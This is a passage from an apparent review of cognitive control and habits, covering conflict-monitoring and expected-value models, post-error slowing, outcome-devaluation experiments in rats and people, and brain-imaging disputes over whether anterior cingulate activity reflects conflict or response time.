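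In this theory, conflict is still one sign that control is too weak. Errors, delays, negative feedback and pain can also be signs of this. An unexpected cue can also change the identity of the control signal, so that the person switches to a different task. Shenhav and colleagues treat exploration similarly. People tend to choose the option with the highest known reward, and they need control to override this default and try another option.

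*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* suggests that the theory can explain control over habits without a homunculus. This seems to overstate what the theory explains, because the formula defines a good decision but something still has to list the possible control signals and estimate their results. This is hardest in an unfamiliar situation, where the person has little idea what careful thought would achieve. Wrong habits carried out confidently also remain a problem. If the driver's estimate of her situation does not include that she is going to the shops, the habitual turn looks both successful and effortless.

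In a related proposal, Mozer, Colagrosso and Huber suggest in *A Rational Analysis of Cognitive Control in a Speeded Discrimination Task* that people respond when the expected chance of error plus a penalty for elapsed time is lowest. On this view, activity in the anterior cingulate reflects the expected penalty for the decision. The researchers acknowledge that the available brain scans fit both their account and conflict monitoring.

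### Choosing the more certain controller

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe two controllers that evaluate actions in parallel. The habitual controller stores one number for each action, representing how much reward usually follows. The planning controller works out each action's consequences step by step. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever and then put its head into a food tray. If the food later makes the rat ill, the planning controller's estimate for pressing the lever falls at once, but the habitual controller's stored number stays the same because it contains no information about which food the lever brings.

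Each controller also keeps track of how uncertain its estimate is, measured as a variance. The rule for choosing between them is

$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}\bar{Q}_{\text{plan}}(s,a) & \text{if } \operatorname{Var}_{\text{plan}}(s,a) < \operatorname{Var}_{\text{habit}}(s,a)\\[4pt] \bar{Q}_{\text{habit}}(s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is a controller's average estimate of the value of action $a$ in situation $s$. The animal then tends to choose the action with the highest $Q$.

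Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain because it can apply each new experience to the whole task at once. The habitual controller needs more trials because it passes information back only one step at a time. After long training, the habitual controller's estimates can become more certain than the planner's. Daw and colleagues assume that every step of planning adds some error, while recalling a stored number adds almost none. In their simulations, the habitual controller eventually controlled the lever press, which is two steps from the food, while the planner still controlled the final step into the tray. The planner also kept control of the lever press when the task had two actions that led to two different foods, because the rat then had less experience of each.

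Suppose that after long training, and after the food has made the rat ill, the planner values the lever press at 0.1 with a variance of 0.02, while the habitual controller values it at 0.8 with a variance of 0.01. The rule picks 0.8 because its variance is lower, and the rat keeps pressing. Since the rule compares only the variances, even a very large disagreement between the values has no effect on the choice. In this model, the general capacity to plan survives practice and already provides the better answer, but it does not control the rat's behavior.

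An unexpected change in the task favors the planner, because past experience becomes less relevant and the planner makes better use of scarce data. The two controllers may also be less separate than the model assumes. In *How Habit Learning Guides Planning*, Mittenbühler, Durach and colleagues (2025) found that people planning routes through a maze used learned habits while planning. The researchers suggest that habits help people decide when to plan and which possible futures to consider. If so, a strong habit could mislead the planner too, by keeping it from considering the best alternative.

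### Where the predictions differ

The table shows what each model predicts about the signal for control. The last column describes a habit that is strong, wrong and unopposed.

| Model | Novelty | Conflict | Error | Confident wrong habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict monitoring (Botvinick and colleagues) | Signal if several responses compete, none if no response comes to mind | Control rises on the next trial | Signal if the correct response becomes active late | Almost no signal |
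| Negative prediction error (Holroyd and Coles) | Signal only if the result is worse than expected | No signal from competition alone | Strong signal if the person expected success | Signal only after a bad result |
| Predicted response-outcome model (Alexander and Brown) | Strong signal if a familiar outcome fails to occur | Signal through predicted outcomes | Strong signal if errors are rare, weak if they are common | Signal only after an expected outcome fails to occur |
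| Expected value of control (Shenhav and colleagues) | Control rises if effort seems likely to pay | Control rises if the benefit exceeds the cost | Control rises, or the person changes task | No signal unless the person detects that the habit will fail |
| Arbitration by uncertainty (Daw and colleagues) | Planning takes over | No direct effect | Matters only if it changes the uncertainties | The habit stays in charge |

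The conflict and expected-value models differ clearly on hopeless tasks. Suppose someone has to identify a letter so blurred that concentrating doesn't help, and two answers seem equally likely. Conflict is high on every trial, so under the conflict model control keeps increasing. Under the expected-value model, the person should stop trying, because effort is a burden and brings no benefit.

Some of these models may be compatible, because conflict and surprise could both be inputs to a calculation of expected value. Vassena, Holroyd and Alexander (2017), in *Computational Models of Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, describe a shift from early models that each explained a limited set of findings to later ones concerned with effort. Vriens and colleagues have since proposed a learning model to explain surprise, value and control together. A recent experiment seemed to show that learning models explain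 cingulate responses better than a control model does, but *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026) questions the evidence for that control model and the predictions drawn from it.

### Before and after the problem

In a distinction associated with Todd Braver and colleagues, reactive control begins after a problem appears, while proactive control begins earlier, in response to a warning. A driver who reaches a barrier, brakes and looks for another street is using reactive control. If she sees a "road closed ahead" sign two junctions earlier and starts to plan, she is using proactive control.

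The conflict rule is reactive because it sets control from past conflict alone. A road sign would not change the level of control unless it caused conflict. When $\lambda$ is high, though, the carry-over from earlier trials can look like preparation. The expected-value formula, by contrast, can include a road sign as part of the state.

Brown and Alexander's 2017 model has separate mechanisms for reactive and proactive control. When an action leads to a bad and surprising result, the reactive mechanism inhibits that action. Unless something else goes wrong, the inhibition falls by three-quarters on each later trial. Proactive control lasts longer. The model learns which situations tend to lead to bad outcomes, gives more weight to worse ones, and uses these predictions to favor or suppress actions in advance.

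Proactive control partly solves the problem of a wrong habit that triggers no conflict. If the driver tells herself before leaving on Saturday to go left at the bank, the bank can activate the correct turn when she reaches it. The two turns then compete, and a conflict monitor can detect the competition. But she has to know in advance which habit is likely to mislead her. When the danger is completely new, she has no warning cue to learn from, and control can only be reactive.

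## Behavioral experiments on conflict, error and habit

Botvinick and colleagues proposed that conflict brings control back. If so, people should handle a conflicting item better just after another one, and they usually do. In 1992 Gabriele Gratton, Michael Coles and Emanuel Donchin reported that misleading neighbors in the flanker task slowed people less after an incongruent row than after a congruent one. Researchers call this conflict adaptation and have also found it in the Stroop task and several others.

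The effect is small. Interference in such tasks is often 50 to 100 milliseconds, and it commonly shrinks by 10 to 30 just after an incongruent row. In an invented but typical example, a person who has just answered a congruent row takes 420 milliseconds to answer another congruent row and 500 to answer an incongruent one, so interference is 80 milliseconds. Just after an incongruent row, the times are 430 and 485, so interference is 55 milliseconds, or 25 less.

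### Repetition and learned pairings

Some of this effect may come from repetition between displays rather than from control. The simplest flanker task has only four displays, because the target can point left or right and so can its neighbors. When one incongruent row follows another, either the whole display repeats or both parts change. When an incongruent row follows a congruent one, only one part changes. People respond slowly to these partial repetitions, probably because the repeated part brings back a memory of the previous pairing, which no longer fits. Incongruent rows would then be harder after congruent ones even if nobody adjusted their attention. In 2003 Ulrich Mayr, Edward Awh and Paul Laurey found that conflict adaptation disappeared from their flanker results when they left out exact repetitions.

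Using more stimuli avoids most repetitions but can create another problem by letting people predict the answer from the word. In a Stroop task with four colors, experimenters often make half of the items congruent. The word "red" then appears in red on half of its trials and in each of the other three colors on only a sixth. People learn these pairings and may rely on them more after a congruent item, when the prediction has just been right.

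James Schmidt and Daniel Weissman controlled for both problems in 2014. Their task alternated between two sets of stimuli and responses, such as left and right on one trial and up and down on the next, so no stimulus or response could repeat on consecutive trials. Within each set, every distractor appeared equally often with every target. Interference still shrank after conflict, so the two problems don't explain the whole effect. The remaining effect seems easier to find when the distractor appears shortly before the target, as in their task, than in the standard flanker and Stroop tasks.

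The remaining effect could still be a form of memory. Badre describes a theory in which people store the control setting they used, such as a narrow focus of attention, together with the stimulus and response. Seeing the same item again, but not a new one, would bring back the setting. This theory can't easily explain Schmidt and Weissman's result, because their consecutive trials had no items in common. Badre also notes that people show less interference when they can earn a reward. The expected-value theory predicts this, but the conflict formula has no term for reward.

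A correct answer to a conflicting item may not come from deliberate control. In *Intended actions and unexpected outcomes*, Cheyne, Ferrari and Cheyne (2012) showed 12 people a digit every 1.15 seconds. Participants pressed the same key for every digit except 3, which required a different finger or the other hand. Only a fifth of the digits were 3s, so the usual key became the default. People sped up just before they wrongly pressed it for a 3, which suggests that their responses had become automatic. But they sped up even more before their fastest correct switches. Cheyne and colleagues infer that holding back the default response can also become partly automatic.

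### Slowing after an error

People also tend to slow down after a mistake, sometimes considerably, even on a simple task. *Foreshadowing of Performance Accuracy by Event-Related Potentials* describes an experiment in which people normally took about 268 milliseconds to respond, and about 92 milliseconds longer just after an error. Skilled typists also slow down after mistyping a letter.

In the conflict-monitoring model, people slow down after an error because conflict from the error makes them more cautious, so this post-error slowing is a return of control. *Post-error slowing in sequential action* calls such explanations functional. In non-functional explanations, people slow down because the error has disrupted their processing. Accuracy should help distinguish the two, since only caution should make the next response more accurate.

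Errors are also rare in most experiments, so people might slow down because something unusual has happened. Notebaert, Houtman and colleagues (2009), in *Post-error slowing*, tested this by adjusting the difficulty of a task so that errors were rare in some conditions and correct responses were rare in others. People slowed down after whichever was rare. In a second experiment, they also slowed down after rare tones unrelated to their performance. Notebaert and colleagues' explanation, called the orienting account, is that infrequent events draw attention away from the task.

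Later evidence from a task with very frequent errors fits this account. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* reports two experiments in which people made inappropriate movements on 69% and 76% of trials. They did not slow down afterward, and in the second experiment they started their next movement about 11 milliseconds sooner.

Results on accuracy after an error are mixed. *Errors Disrupt Subsequent Early Attentional Processes* cites some studies in which accuracy improved and others in which it fell. In *The road to an adaptive orienting account for error monitoring*, Notebaert reports that after errors people make more errors and are worse at detecting a simple target. *Testing theories of post-error slowing*, however, supports the functional explanation. It analyzes a very large set of trials in which people judged whether strings of letters were words, using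 a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. After errors, people mainly raised the threshold, waiting for more evidence before they responded, and there was no sign that distraction had slowed them.

The time between trials may explain part of the disagreement. The orienting account predicts a drop in accuracy mainly when the next stimulus comes soon after the error, before attention has returned to the task. In *The Pupillary Orienting Response Predicts Adaptive Behavioral Adjustment after Errors*, Murphy, van Moort and Nieuwenhuis (2016) left long gaps between stimuli and measured how much people's pupils widened, a common sign of orienting, after each error. A larger response predicted more slowing and a better chance that the next answer would be correct. Orienting might therefore distract people at first but help them adjust if they have enough time.

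A longer gap does not always help, though. Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *People are more error-prone after committing an error*, used a forced-response task, in which the experimenter fixes the moment of the response. People had to press one of four keys two seconds after each trial began, while the symbol that told them which key to press appeared at a random time before then. They could not slow down, so any change in accuracy had to come from how well they processed the symbol in the time available. Adkins and colleagues modeled the chance of a correct response after $t$ milliseconds as

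$$P(\text{correct}\mid t) = \alpha\,[1-F(t)] + \beta\,F(t)$$

where $F(t)$ is the probability that the person has finished preparing a response, $\alpha$ is the chance of guessing correctly before then, and $\beta$ is the chance of actually producing the correct response once preparation is complete. If errors slowed people's thinking, $F(t)$ would rise later. If errors made slips more likely, $\beta$ would fall.

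Only $\beta$ changed reliably. In the first experiment, with 46 people and a one-second gap between trials, preparation took about half a second on average, and $\beta$ fell from 0.97 after a correct response to 0.96 after an error. With no gap, it fell from 0.96 to 0.91, so slips became about twice as common. People were still less accurate after errors when the gap was two seconds. Many of the slips repeated the previous mistake. Adkins and colleagues suggest that slowing in ordinary tasks may compensate for this impairment. If so, a person could benefit from slowing down and still be no more accurate than before the error.

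People may also detect an error without adjusting to it. *Context Specificity of Post-Error and Post-Conflict Cognitive Control Adjustments* discusses Stroop experiments by Greg Hajcak and Robert Simons in which people sometimes made two errors in a row. Their brains responded as usual to the first error, but the people slowed less than usual before making the second. Post-error slowing is therefore weak evidence that control has returned, unless accuracy also improves or the experiment rules out that people slowed because errors are rare.

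### Testing for a habit

Slowing and interference do not show whether a person or animal is acting with a goal in mind. Researchers test this with outcome devaluation, which makes the result of an action less desirable and checks whether the action changes. The main version uses rats:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. In many of the experiments below, a press earned a pellet only after a random interval that averaged 30 seconds.
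2. The experimenters take the lever away. Rats in the "paired" group eat the pellets and then receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them sick, until they refuse the pellets. The "unpaired" group gets the same food and injections on different days and goes on eating the pellets.
3. The lever returns, but pressing it no longer produces anything. The rats therefore can't discover during the test that pressing brings the unpleasant food. They have to combine what they learned about the lever with what they learned about the pellets.
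4. The experimenters compare the two groups. If the paired rats press less, the action is goal-directed. If both groups press equally often, it is a habit.

In a 1982 experiment, Christopher Adams found that devaluing the pellets made rats press a lever less if they had earned 100 pellets in training, but not if they had earned 500. Steinfeld (2019), in *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*, describes this as the standard evidence that practice turns actions into habits.

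One weakness of the test is that it identifies a habit by the absence of a difference. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that an animal might also keep pressing because it is confused, has forgotten something, or can't connect the lever with the new value of the food. They also note that even heavily trained rats, which seem unable to stop in step 3, soon press less when pressing does deliver the devalued pellet.

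### Making a habit goal-directed again

Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, recalls driving toward his laboratory one Sunday when he had meant to go to the grocery store. He realized his mistake and drove to the store. His research group has found several ways to produce a similar recovery in rats.

Surprising rats with food can make a habit goal-directed again. In *Unexpected food outcomes can return a habit to goal-directed action*, Bouton, Broomer and colleagues (2020) trained rats to press a lever for a pellet until pressing no longer changed when the pellet was devalued, and so had become a habit. Other rats had the same training, except that in the last session the lever produced a different pellet, sucrose instead of grain or grain instead of sucrose. When the experimenters then devalued the original pellet, these rats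 pressed less. In another experiment, the surprise was unrelated to the lever. Rats that had already formed the habit and learned to avoid the pellet were unexpectedly fed a different pellet for 30 minutes just before the test. This also made their pressing goal-directed again.

Trask, Shipman and colleagues (2020), in *Some factors that restore goal-direction to a habitual behavior*, found a similar effect when they taught rats a second response in a different chamber toward the end of training on the first. According to Bouton, the second response was unnecessary, because free pellets in the other chamber had the same effect. But the first response remained a habit if training on the second began only after training on the first had ended.

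These surprises were not unpleasant for the rats, and free food was presumably better than expected, so the theory that the brain responds to worse-than-expected results has trouble explaining their effects. The effects fit more easily with Alexander and Brown's broader idea of surprise, although that model concerns a brain signal and was not designed to predict when habits give way.

Surprise during training may also prevent habits from forming. In experiments by Eric Thrailkill and colleagues that Bouton reviews, rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was on. Pressing became a habit when every tone brought at least one pellet, but stayed goal-directed when only half of the tones did, even though the total number of pellets was the same. In related experiments with uncertain reward, rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 pellets. Bouton suggests that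 animals stop attending to an action once its result is predictable. However, when the signal was a lever sliding into the chamber instead of a tone, rats formed habits even if only half of the signals led to food.

A change of surroundings can also restore goal-directed behavior. Steinfeld used chambers that differed in smell, floor and wall markings. Sixteen rats had three training sessions in chamber A, with 30 pellets per session, and then 12 more sessions in chamber B, normally enough to create a habit. After the experimenters devalued the pellets in both chambers, the paired rats pressed less than the unpaired rats in A, but the two groups did not differ reliably in B. The same rats thus seemed to press out of habit in B but in a goal-directed way in A.

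Returning to the original chamber might have reminded the rats of their early training. To check this, Steinfeld repeated the experiment with 48 rats and tested half of them in a third chamber, C, where they had never pressed a lever. Devaluation reduced pressing about as much in C as in A, so leaving the place where the habit had formed was enough to make pressing sensitive to devaluation again.

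The evidence is less clear than this description suggests. In both experiments, the paired rats also pressed somewhat less in B, where they supposedly had a habit. The difference was not statistically significant in either experiment, though it came closer to significance in the larger one. Steinfeld did not find a significant difference between the effect of devaluation in B and its effect in the other chambers, the comparison on which the conclusion depends. In another of his experiments, 12 sessions of training produced a response that was goal-directed on the rats' first day in a new chamber but looked like a habit again on the second. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, a habit weakened in a new chamber but remained a habit.

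Even so, several different procedures support the same conclusion, and another laboratory has found a similar result. Fujimaki (2024), in *Resurgence of goal‐directed actions and habits*, reports that a habit that returned after the experimenters had stopped rewarding it came back as a goal-directed action. Bouton compares habit learning to extinction, in which an animal stops responding because the response no longer brings food. Extinction suppresses the original learning in a particular place without erasing it, and he thinks a habit suppresses goal-directed control in much the same way. He thinks a surprise might restore that control by making the situation feel new, or by drawing the animal's attention back to what it is doing.

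These results count against a recent model by Omar Perez and Anthony Dickinson, who assume that habits erase the earlier knowledge. The results fit better with models in which both kinds of learning persist, such as the two-controller model of Daw and colleagues. But Bouton doubts that such models can yet explain why a change of place matters so much, or why habits form when rewards are predictable but not when they are uncertain.

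### Looking for habits in people

Researchers have had trouble producing habits in people through extra practice. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people with more training on a simple task kept responding for a snack they no longer wanted. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* later described five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, in which extra practice did not make people's responses more habitual. Two used Tricomi's task.

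Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) suspected that laboratory training was too short, too concentrated and too unlike everyday life. For *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, they put a game on people's own phones. Players could open it at any time to search for gold, which was worth real money. On the third day for one group and the tenth day for two others, the game displayed a message that the player's warehouse was full. Any more gold found that day would be worthless, but opening the game would still have a small cost.

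People with longer training responded less to this change. In the fitted statistical model, people opened the game about 88% less often after short training, and 77% and 72% less often in the two long-training groups. So even after ten days, most of the behavior depended on its reward. A separate index of how much each person adapted did not differ between short and long training, although its distribution suggested that some people in the long-training groups had formed a habit and others had not.

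One possible reason for the earlier failures is that people notice more quickly than rats that a task has changed. Bouton suggests that the experiments may have created habits that some unnoticed feature of the procedure then switched off. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn of the opposite mistake, in which a goal-directed action looks like a habit because the experiment did not reduce the value of the reward enough. This is a risk with snacks, since someone who has eaten a lot of chocolate may still want a little more. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* similarly concludes that cues can still prompt people to seek a reward after a weak devaluation, but much less after a strong one.

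A habit may also exist without showing in behavior. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (2019), Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues had people practice pressing particular keys for particular symbols for four days, then changed some of the pairings. People learned the new pairings easily and responded correctly when they had enough time, so an ordinary test would have found no habit. But in a forced-response task like the one Adkins and colleagues used later, people often pressed the old key when they had only about 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare.

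Hardwick and colleagues explain this with a model in which the symbol automatically triggers preparation of the old response, and the person replaces it with the correct one if there is time. Suppose the old response is ready after 350 milliseconds and the new one after 600. Someone who has to respond at 300 milliseconds can only guess. At 450 they will probably press the old key, and at 800 they will press the new one. More practice made the old response ready sooner, which widened the period in which it could cause mistakes. This model differs from that of Daw and colleagues, in which a habit can keep control indefinitely if its estimate is more certain. Hardwick and colleagues' model is closer to Balleine and Dezfouli's suggestion that a fast habit may be over before goal-directed control can begin.

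A cue can mislead people after much less practice. In *Action Slips in Food Choices* (2023), people learned which way to push a joystick when a screen was blue or green to earn points toward jellybeans or potato chips. Later they were told which snack was available and waited for the screen to change color before responding. When the color did not match the available snack, it drew them toward the response they had learned for that color. The researchers consider both a single learning process and a separate habit system as explanations, so such a slip does not prove that a habit has formed.

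Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi (2020), in *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, avoided having to train habits by using associations that people already had. In their first experiment, 25 students saw red and green traffic lights and another 25 saw blue and purple ones. Each light lasted only 400 milliseconds. In each phase, students had to press a key for one color, which appeared on 100 trials, and hold back for the other, which appeared on 20. The rule reversed in the second phase. Students who saw red and green lights were more accurate when green meant "press" and red meant "don't press" than under the opposite rule. Those who saw blue and purple lights did equally well with both rules.

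Ceceli and colleagues then tried to help people override the familiar meanings. In the second experiment, feedback on their performance was not enough. In the third, the same kind of feedback plus a chance to earn money removed the disadvantage of the reversed rule. Control returned and improved performance, which fits the expected-value theory. It is less clear that they broke a habit in the sense used in the rat experiments, because they changed the rule and not the value of a reward. Their task is more like a Stroop task with traffic lights.

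### Instructions and years of practice

In most of the human experiments, people know what has changed before the test begins. Stroop participants are told to name the color, Ceceli's students knew that green now meant "don't press", and Hardwick's participants had already learned the new keys. These experiments can therefore show whether people can still follow a goal after practice, and how much time or motivation they need. They can't show whether people would have noticed the change on their own, as the driver has to when the road is closed.

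Bouton's experiments come closer to testing what triggers the switch, because the rats received no instructions. The switch also appears to be useful, since it makes sense to press less for a food that causes sickness. But devaluation shows only that the food's current value influences the response, not that the rat thinks slowly or works out a new plan, as the driver needs to do. None of the restoration experiments gave the rats a new problem to solve.

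The amount of practice also limits how far the results apply. Players of Gera's game typically opened it about 54 times a day for eight to ten seconds each time, or little more than an hour of play before the tenth day. Someone who commutes for an hour a day has had about 2,500 hours of practice after ten years. Reading and the meaning of traffic lights are exceptions, because people already have years of experience with both when they come to the laboratory. Even then, the students' response differed from the one drivers practice, since they pressed a computer key and drivers learn to brake for a red light.

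## Brain activity when practiced people meet novelty, conflict or error

People can slow down for several reasons, so behavior alone often can't show that they have returned to deliberate control. Practice usually lowers activity in frontal and cingulate regions of the brain, so researchers can also check whether that activity rises again when people meet novelty, conflict or error.

### New words for a practiced task

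In *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning*, Marcus Raichle and colleagues showed people printed nouns and asked them to say a suitable verb for each. Posner, DiGirolamo and Fernandez-Duque (1997), in *Brain Mechanisms of Cognitive Skills*, describe a typical version with 40 simple nouns, where a person might see "hammer" and say "pound". In a comparison condition, people just said the noun. Both conditions involve seeing a word and speaking, so subtracting brain activity in the comparison condition from activity in the verb condition leaves mainly the activity for finding the verb.

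Raichle and colleagues used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow with a small amount of radioactive tracer. Blood flow is an indirect measure of neural activity because active neurons increase their local blood supply. When people first did the task, four areas were more active than when they repeated the nouns: the anterior cingulate cortex, the left prefrontal cortex, the back of the left temporal lobe, and the right side of the cerebellum. After less than 15 minutes of practice with the same list, activity had dropped in all four. It had risen in a visual area on the left and in the cortex in and around the deep fold above each temporal lobe. The pattern now matched that for repeating the nouns, but a new list reversed the changes.

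Posner and colleagues combined the PET results with scalp recordings to estimate when these areas become active. The cingulate probably becomes active about 150 milliseconds after the noun appears, the left frontal area at about 220, and the left posterior area at about 600. The frontal activity therefore comes early enough to influence which verb a person says.

*The effects of practice on the functional anatomy of task performance* reviews this task and a motor task. It compares the early set of regions to scaffolding that supports performance until the brain has stored what it needs. Visual and motor areas are active before and after practice.

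The new list changed the nouns but not the task, so people already knew they had to find a verb and say it aloud. In 15 minutes they had probably memorized a verb for each noun more than they had improved at finding verbs in general. The memorized verbs were no use for the new list, so they had to search again. In the driver's case, this is more like being given a new address than finding the road closed. The result shows that the earlier pattern of activity can return after brief practice, but not that it would return after years of practice. It is also weak evidence about what triggered the return, because PET has to average activity over tens of seconds and can't distinguish a switch at the first new noun from a gradual change over the list.

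*Emotion-induced changes in human medial prefrontal cortex* (2001) repeated the new-list step but examined a different region, the inner surface of the prefrontal cortex. Blood flow there was lower when people read nouns aloud or first produced verbs than when they only looked at the nouns. Practice lowered it further, and the drop was closely related to how much faster people became. With a new list, people slowed down and blood flow returned to about its level before practice.

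A separate behavioral experiment used heart rate and self-reports to measure anxiety during the same task. Anxiety was high at first, fell with practice, and returned with the new list. The researchers concluded that activity in this region reflects an interplay between emotion and performance. Someone facing a new list may therefore be more nervous as well as more in need of deliberate control, and a scan can't easily separate the two. Raichle and colleagues' result came from different areas, but their participants may have been nervous too.

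A later experiment used a memory task instead of verbs. *Novelty modulates human striatal activation and prefrontal–striatal effective connectivity* compared items that 74 people had practiced holding in mind before the scan with items they had not seen. New items produced more activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate, the insula (a region folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes) and the putamen, which is part of the striatum. Patel and colleagues' review had found that activity in the striatum also rises with practice, so it would be too simple to assign routines to the striatum and control to the prefrontal cortex.

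People remembered 82% of the new items correctly and took 721 milliseconds to answer, compared with 93% and 662 milliseconds for the practiced items. So activity in control regions was higher when performance was worse, though people might have done even worse without the extra activity.

New tasks may also change which decisions need the frontoparietal network. In *The Target Selective Neural Response*, Hampshire, Thompson and colleagues (2008) had 20 people watch sequences of pictures for a target, such as a particular face. Some pictures blended the target with another face, which made them hard to classify. People responded only to a question at the end of a sequence, which kept their finger movements out of the measurements. In the first half of the first session, the blend closest to the target produced more activity in frontal and parietal regions than the target itself. With experience,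 the strongest response in the right lower prefrontal cortex shifted from that blend to the target. This suggests that practice can change what a region responds to as well as how strongly. However, the evidence for an extra effect of novelty is fairly weak, because the difference between the blend and the target was not significant over the whole first session and appeared only when Hampshire and colleagues narrowed the analysis to its first half.

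### Paying attention to a practiced movement

In the verb experiments, people had to pay more attention because the words were new. A PET experiment from 1997 separated attention from novelty. Volunteers learned a sequence of eight finger movements by trial and error, then practiced it until they could perform it automatically. In the scanner they performed this sequence as usual, performed it while thinking about each next movement, learned a new sequence, and completed a baseline condition.

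Learning a new sequence of movements activated the upper part of the lateral prefrontal cortex and part of the anterior cingulate, but performing a practiced sequence automatically did not. When people thought about the next movement while performing the practiced sequence, the left prefrontal and right cingulate areas became active again. The instruction to pay attention was enough to bring the activity back, without an unfamiliar sequence, a mistake or a competing response.

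Paying attention produced less activity than learning a new sequence did. The researchers pointed out that people learning a sequence also have to do other things, such as trying out moves, checking whether they were right, and remembering the ones that worked. The experiment could not show which of these accounted for the difference.

This is good evidence that people can choose to bring a practiced movement back under deliberate control, as Norman and Shallice's model assumes. The experimenters told the volunteers when to do it, so the result doesn't show that people would do it at the right moment on their own. It also shows that one can infer little from a scan about whether deliberate control is useful. The volunteers already knew the sequence very well, so thinking about it could improve little, and Norman and Shallice would expect it to make a fluent movement less smooth. Yet some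 of the same regions were active as when people were working out something new.

### Conflict and the next trial

The conflict-monitoring model predicts that the cingulate will respond to conflict on one trial and that control will then increase on the next. In 2004, Kerns, Cohen and colleagues tested this with the Stroop task in *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, accounting for the effects of repeated stimuli and responses.

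Greater conflict-related activity in the cingulate predicted both greater prefrontal activity and a larger adjustment in behavior afterward. This is more informative than a scan that shows both regions active at once, because it links cingulate activity to what happens next. But it is still a correlation. If people become more alert after a difficult item, for example, alertness could increase activity in both regions and improve the next response, even if the cingulate did not trigger either change.

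Many experiments have found that conflict activates this part of the brain. *Neural correlates of interference resolution in the multi-source interference task* pooled scans from a task in which people identify which of three digits differs from the other two while ignoring misleading digits and positions. It found reliable activity in the upper anterior cingulate and neighboring medial frontal areas, and in the right insula, right lower frontal cortex and right putamen. The researchers suggest that the insula signals that something important has happened and the cingulate then monitors the conflict. The pooled scans can't test that sequence because they show only where activity occurs, not how the regions affect each other.

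### Conflict or time spent on the trial

People take longer to respond to incongruent items, which makes nearly all of these scans harder to interpret. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, measures changes in blood oxygen that build up over several seconds. If a region is equally active on every item but stays active until the person responds, slower items will produce a larger signal. In the visual cortex, for example, a checkerboard that flickers for longer produces a larger signal, even though watching it involves no conflict.

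In 2011 Jack Grinband and colleagues argued that differences in response time explained the cingulate's apparent response to conflict. When they compared congruent and incongruent trials with equal response times, the difference in cingulate activity disappeared. When they chose congruent trials that were slower than the incongruent ones, the congruent trials produced more activity.

Nick Yeung, Jonathan Cohen and Matthew Botvinick replied that a slow response is a better sign of conflict than the type of item. In their model, conflict depends on how active the competing responses are, which varies from trial to trial. A person may ignore the word on one incongruent trial and respond quickly with little conflict, then hesitate over a congruent one. Choosing trials with equal response times could therefore also remove the difference in conflict.

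In *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects on EEG*, Beldzik and Ullsperger (2024) tested three proposed markers of conflict. They analyzed fMRI and scalp recordings from 35 people doing the Stroop task and the Simon task. In the Simon task, a colored dot appears on the left or right, and people press a key for its color while ignoring its position. The first marker was activity in the anterior midcingulate cortex, which other researchers often call the dorsal anterior cingulate. The second was activity in a network that included the pre-supplementary motor area and parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex on both sides. The third was midfrontal theta, a rhythm of four to eight cycles per second over the front of the scalp.

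People took 641 milliseconds on average to respond to congruent items and 728 to incongruent ones. Beldzik and Ullsperger first compared all correct trials, then selected trials so that both averages were about 674 milliseconds. Finally, they grouped trials by speed and compared congruent and incongruent trials within each group.

| Marker | All correct trials | Equal average response times | Matched from fastest to slowest |
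|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior midcingulate cortex | Higher for incongruent items | No difference at the peak of the response | No consistent difference |
| Pre-supplementary motor network | Higher for incongruent items | Smaller difference remains | Difference at every speed |
| Midfrontal theta | Higher for incongruent items | Smaller difference remains | Difference only on the fastest trials |

These results support Grinband and colleagues on the cingulate but not on medial frontal cortex as a whole. Beldzik and Ullsperger also use them against the defenders' reply that equal response times mean equal conflict. They argue that if this were true, the pre-supplementary motor network should not respond more to incongruent items than to equally slow congruent ones. They add that the idea of conflict is useless if it covers anything that slows a response.

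Selecting trials discards data, so they also fitted a statistical model to single trials. In simplified form it was

$$\text{brain signal} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{incongruent} + b_2 \times \text{response time}$$

where "incongruent" is 1 for an incongruent item and 0 for a congruent one. If time on the trial explained everything, $b_1$ would be zero. When the previous item had been congruent, $b_1$ was 0.13 standard deviations for the pre-supplementary motor network and 0.05 for the cingulate. Both were statistically significant, so the cingulate may have a small response to conflict that time doesn't explain. But Beldzik and Ullsperger took these measurements at the moment when the difference between the two kinds of item was largest. They acknowledge that this makes the analysis partly circular, and it may exaggerate both numbers.

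Interference was smaller after conflict, at about 75 milliseconds after an incongruent item and 91 after a congruent one. In the model, the pre-supplementary motor network's extra response to incongruent items also fell, from 0.13 to about 0.04 after an incongruent item. The other two markers showed no reliable change.

When four-fifths of the items were congruent, interference from the rare incongruent ones rose from about 65 milliseconds to 101. Yet the cingulate's extra response to incongruent items almost vanished, mostly because its response to congruent items had increased. The conflict model does not predict this, because conflict should have risen along with interference. Beldzik and Ullsperger suggest that the region anticipates when the next incongruent item will come and responds when a congruent one appears instead. This explanation, which they proposed after seeing the result,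 is closer to Alexander and Brown's idea of surprise.

Researchers had a similar dispute about theta. Critics showed in a simulation that a theta rhythm of constant strength would appear more powerful on slower trials only because it lasted longer. Defenders then reanalyzed trials whose response times fell within the same 50 milliseconds, and the effect of conflict remained. Beldzik and Ullsperger's mixed result is not decisive, because the scanner's magnetic field lowers the quality of scalp recordings.

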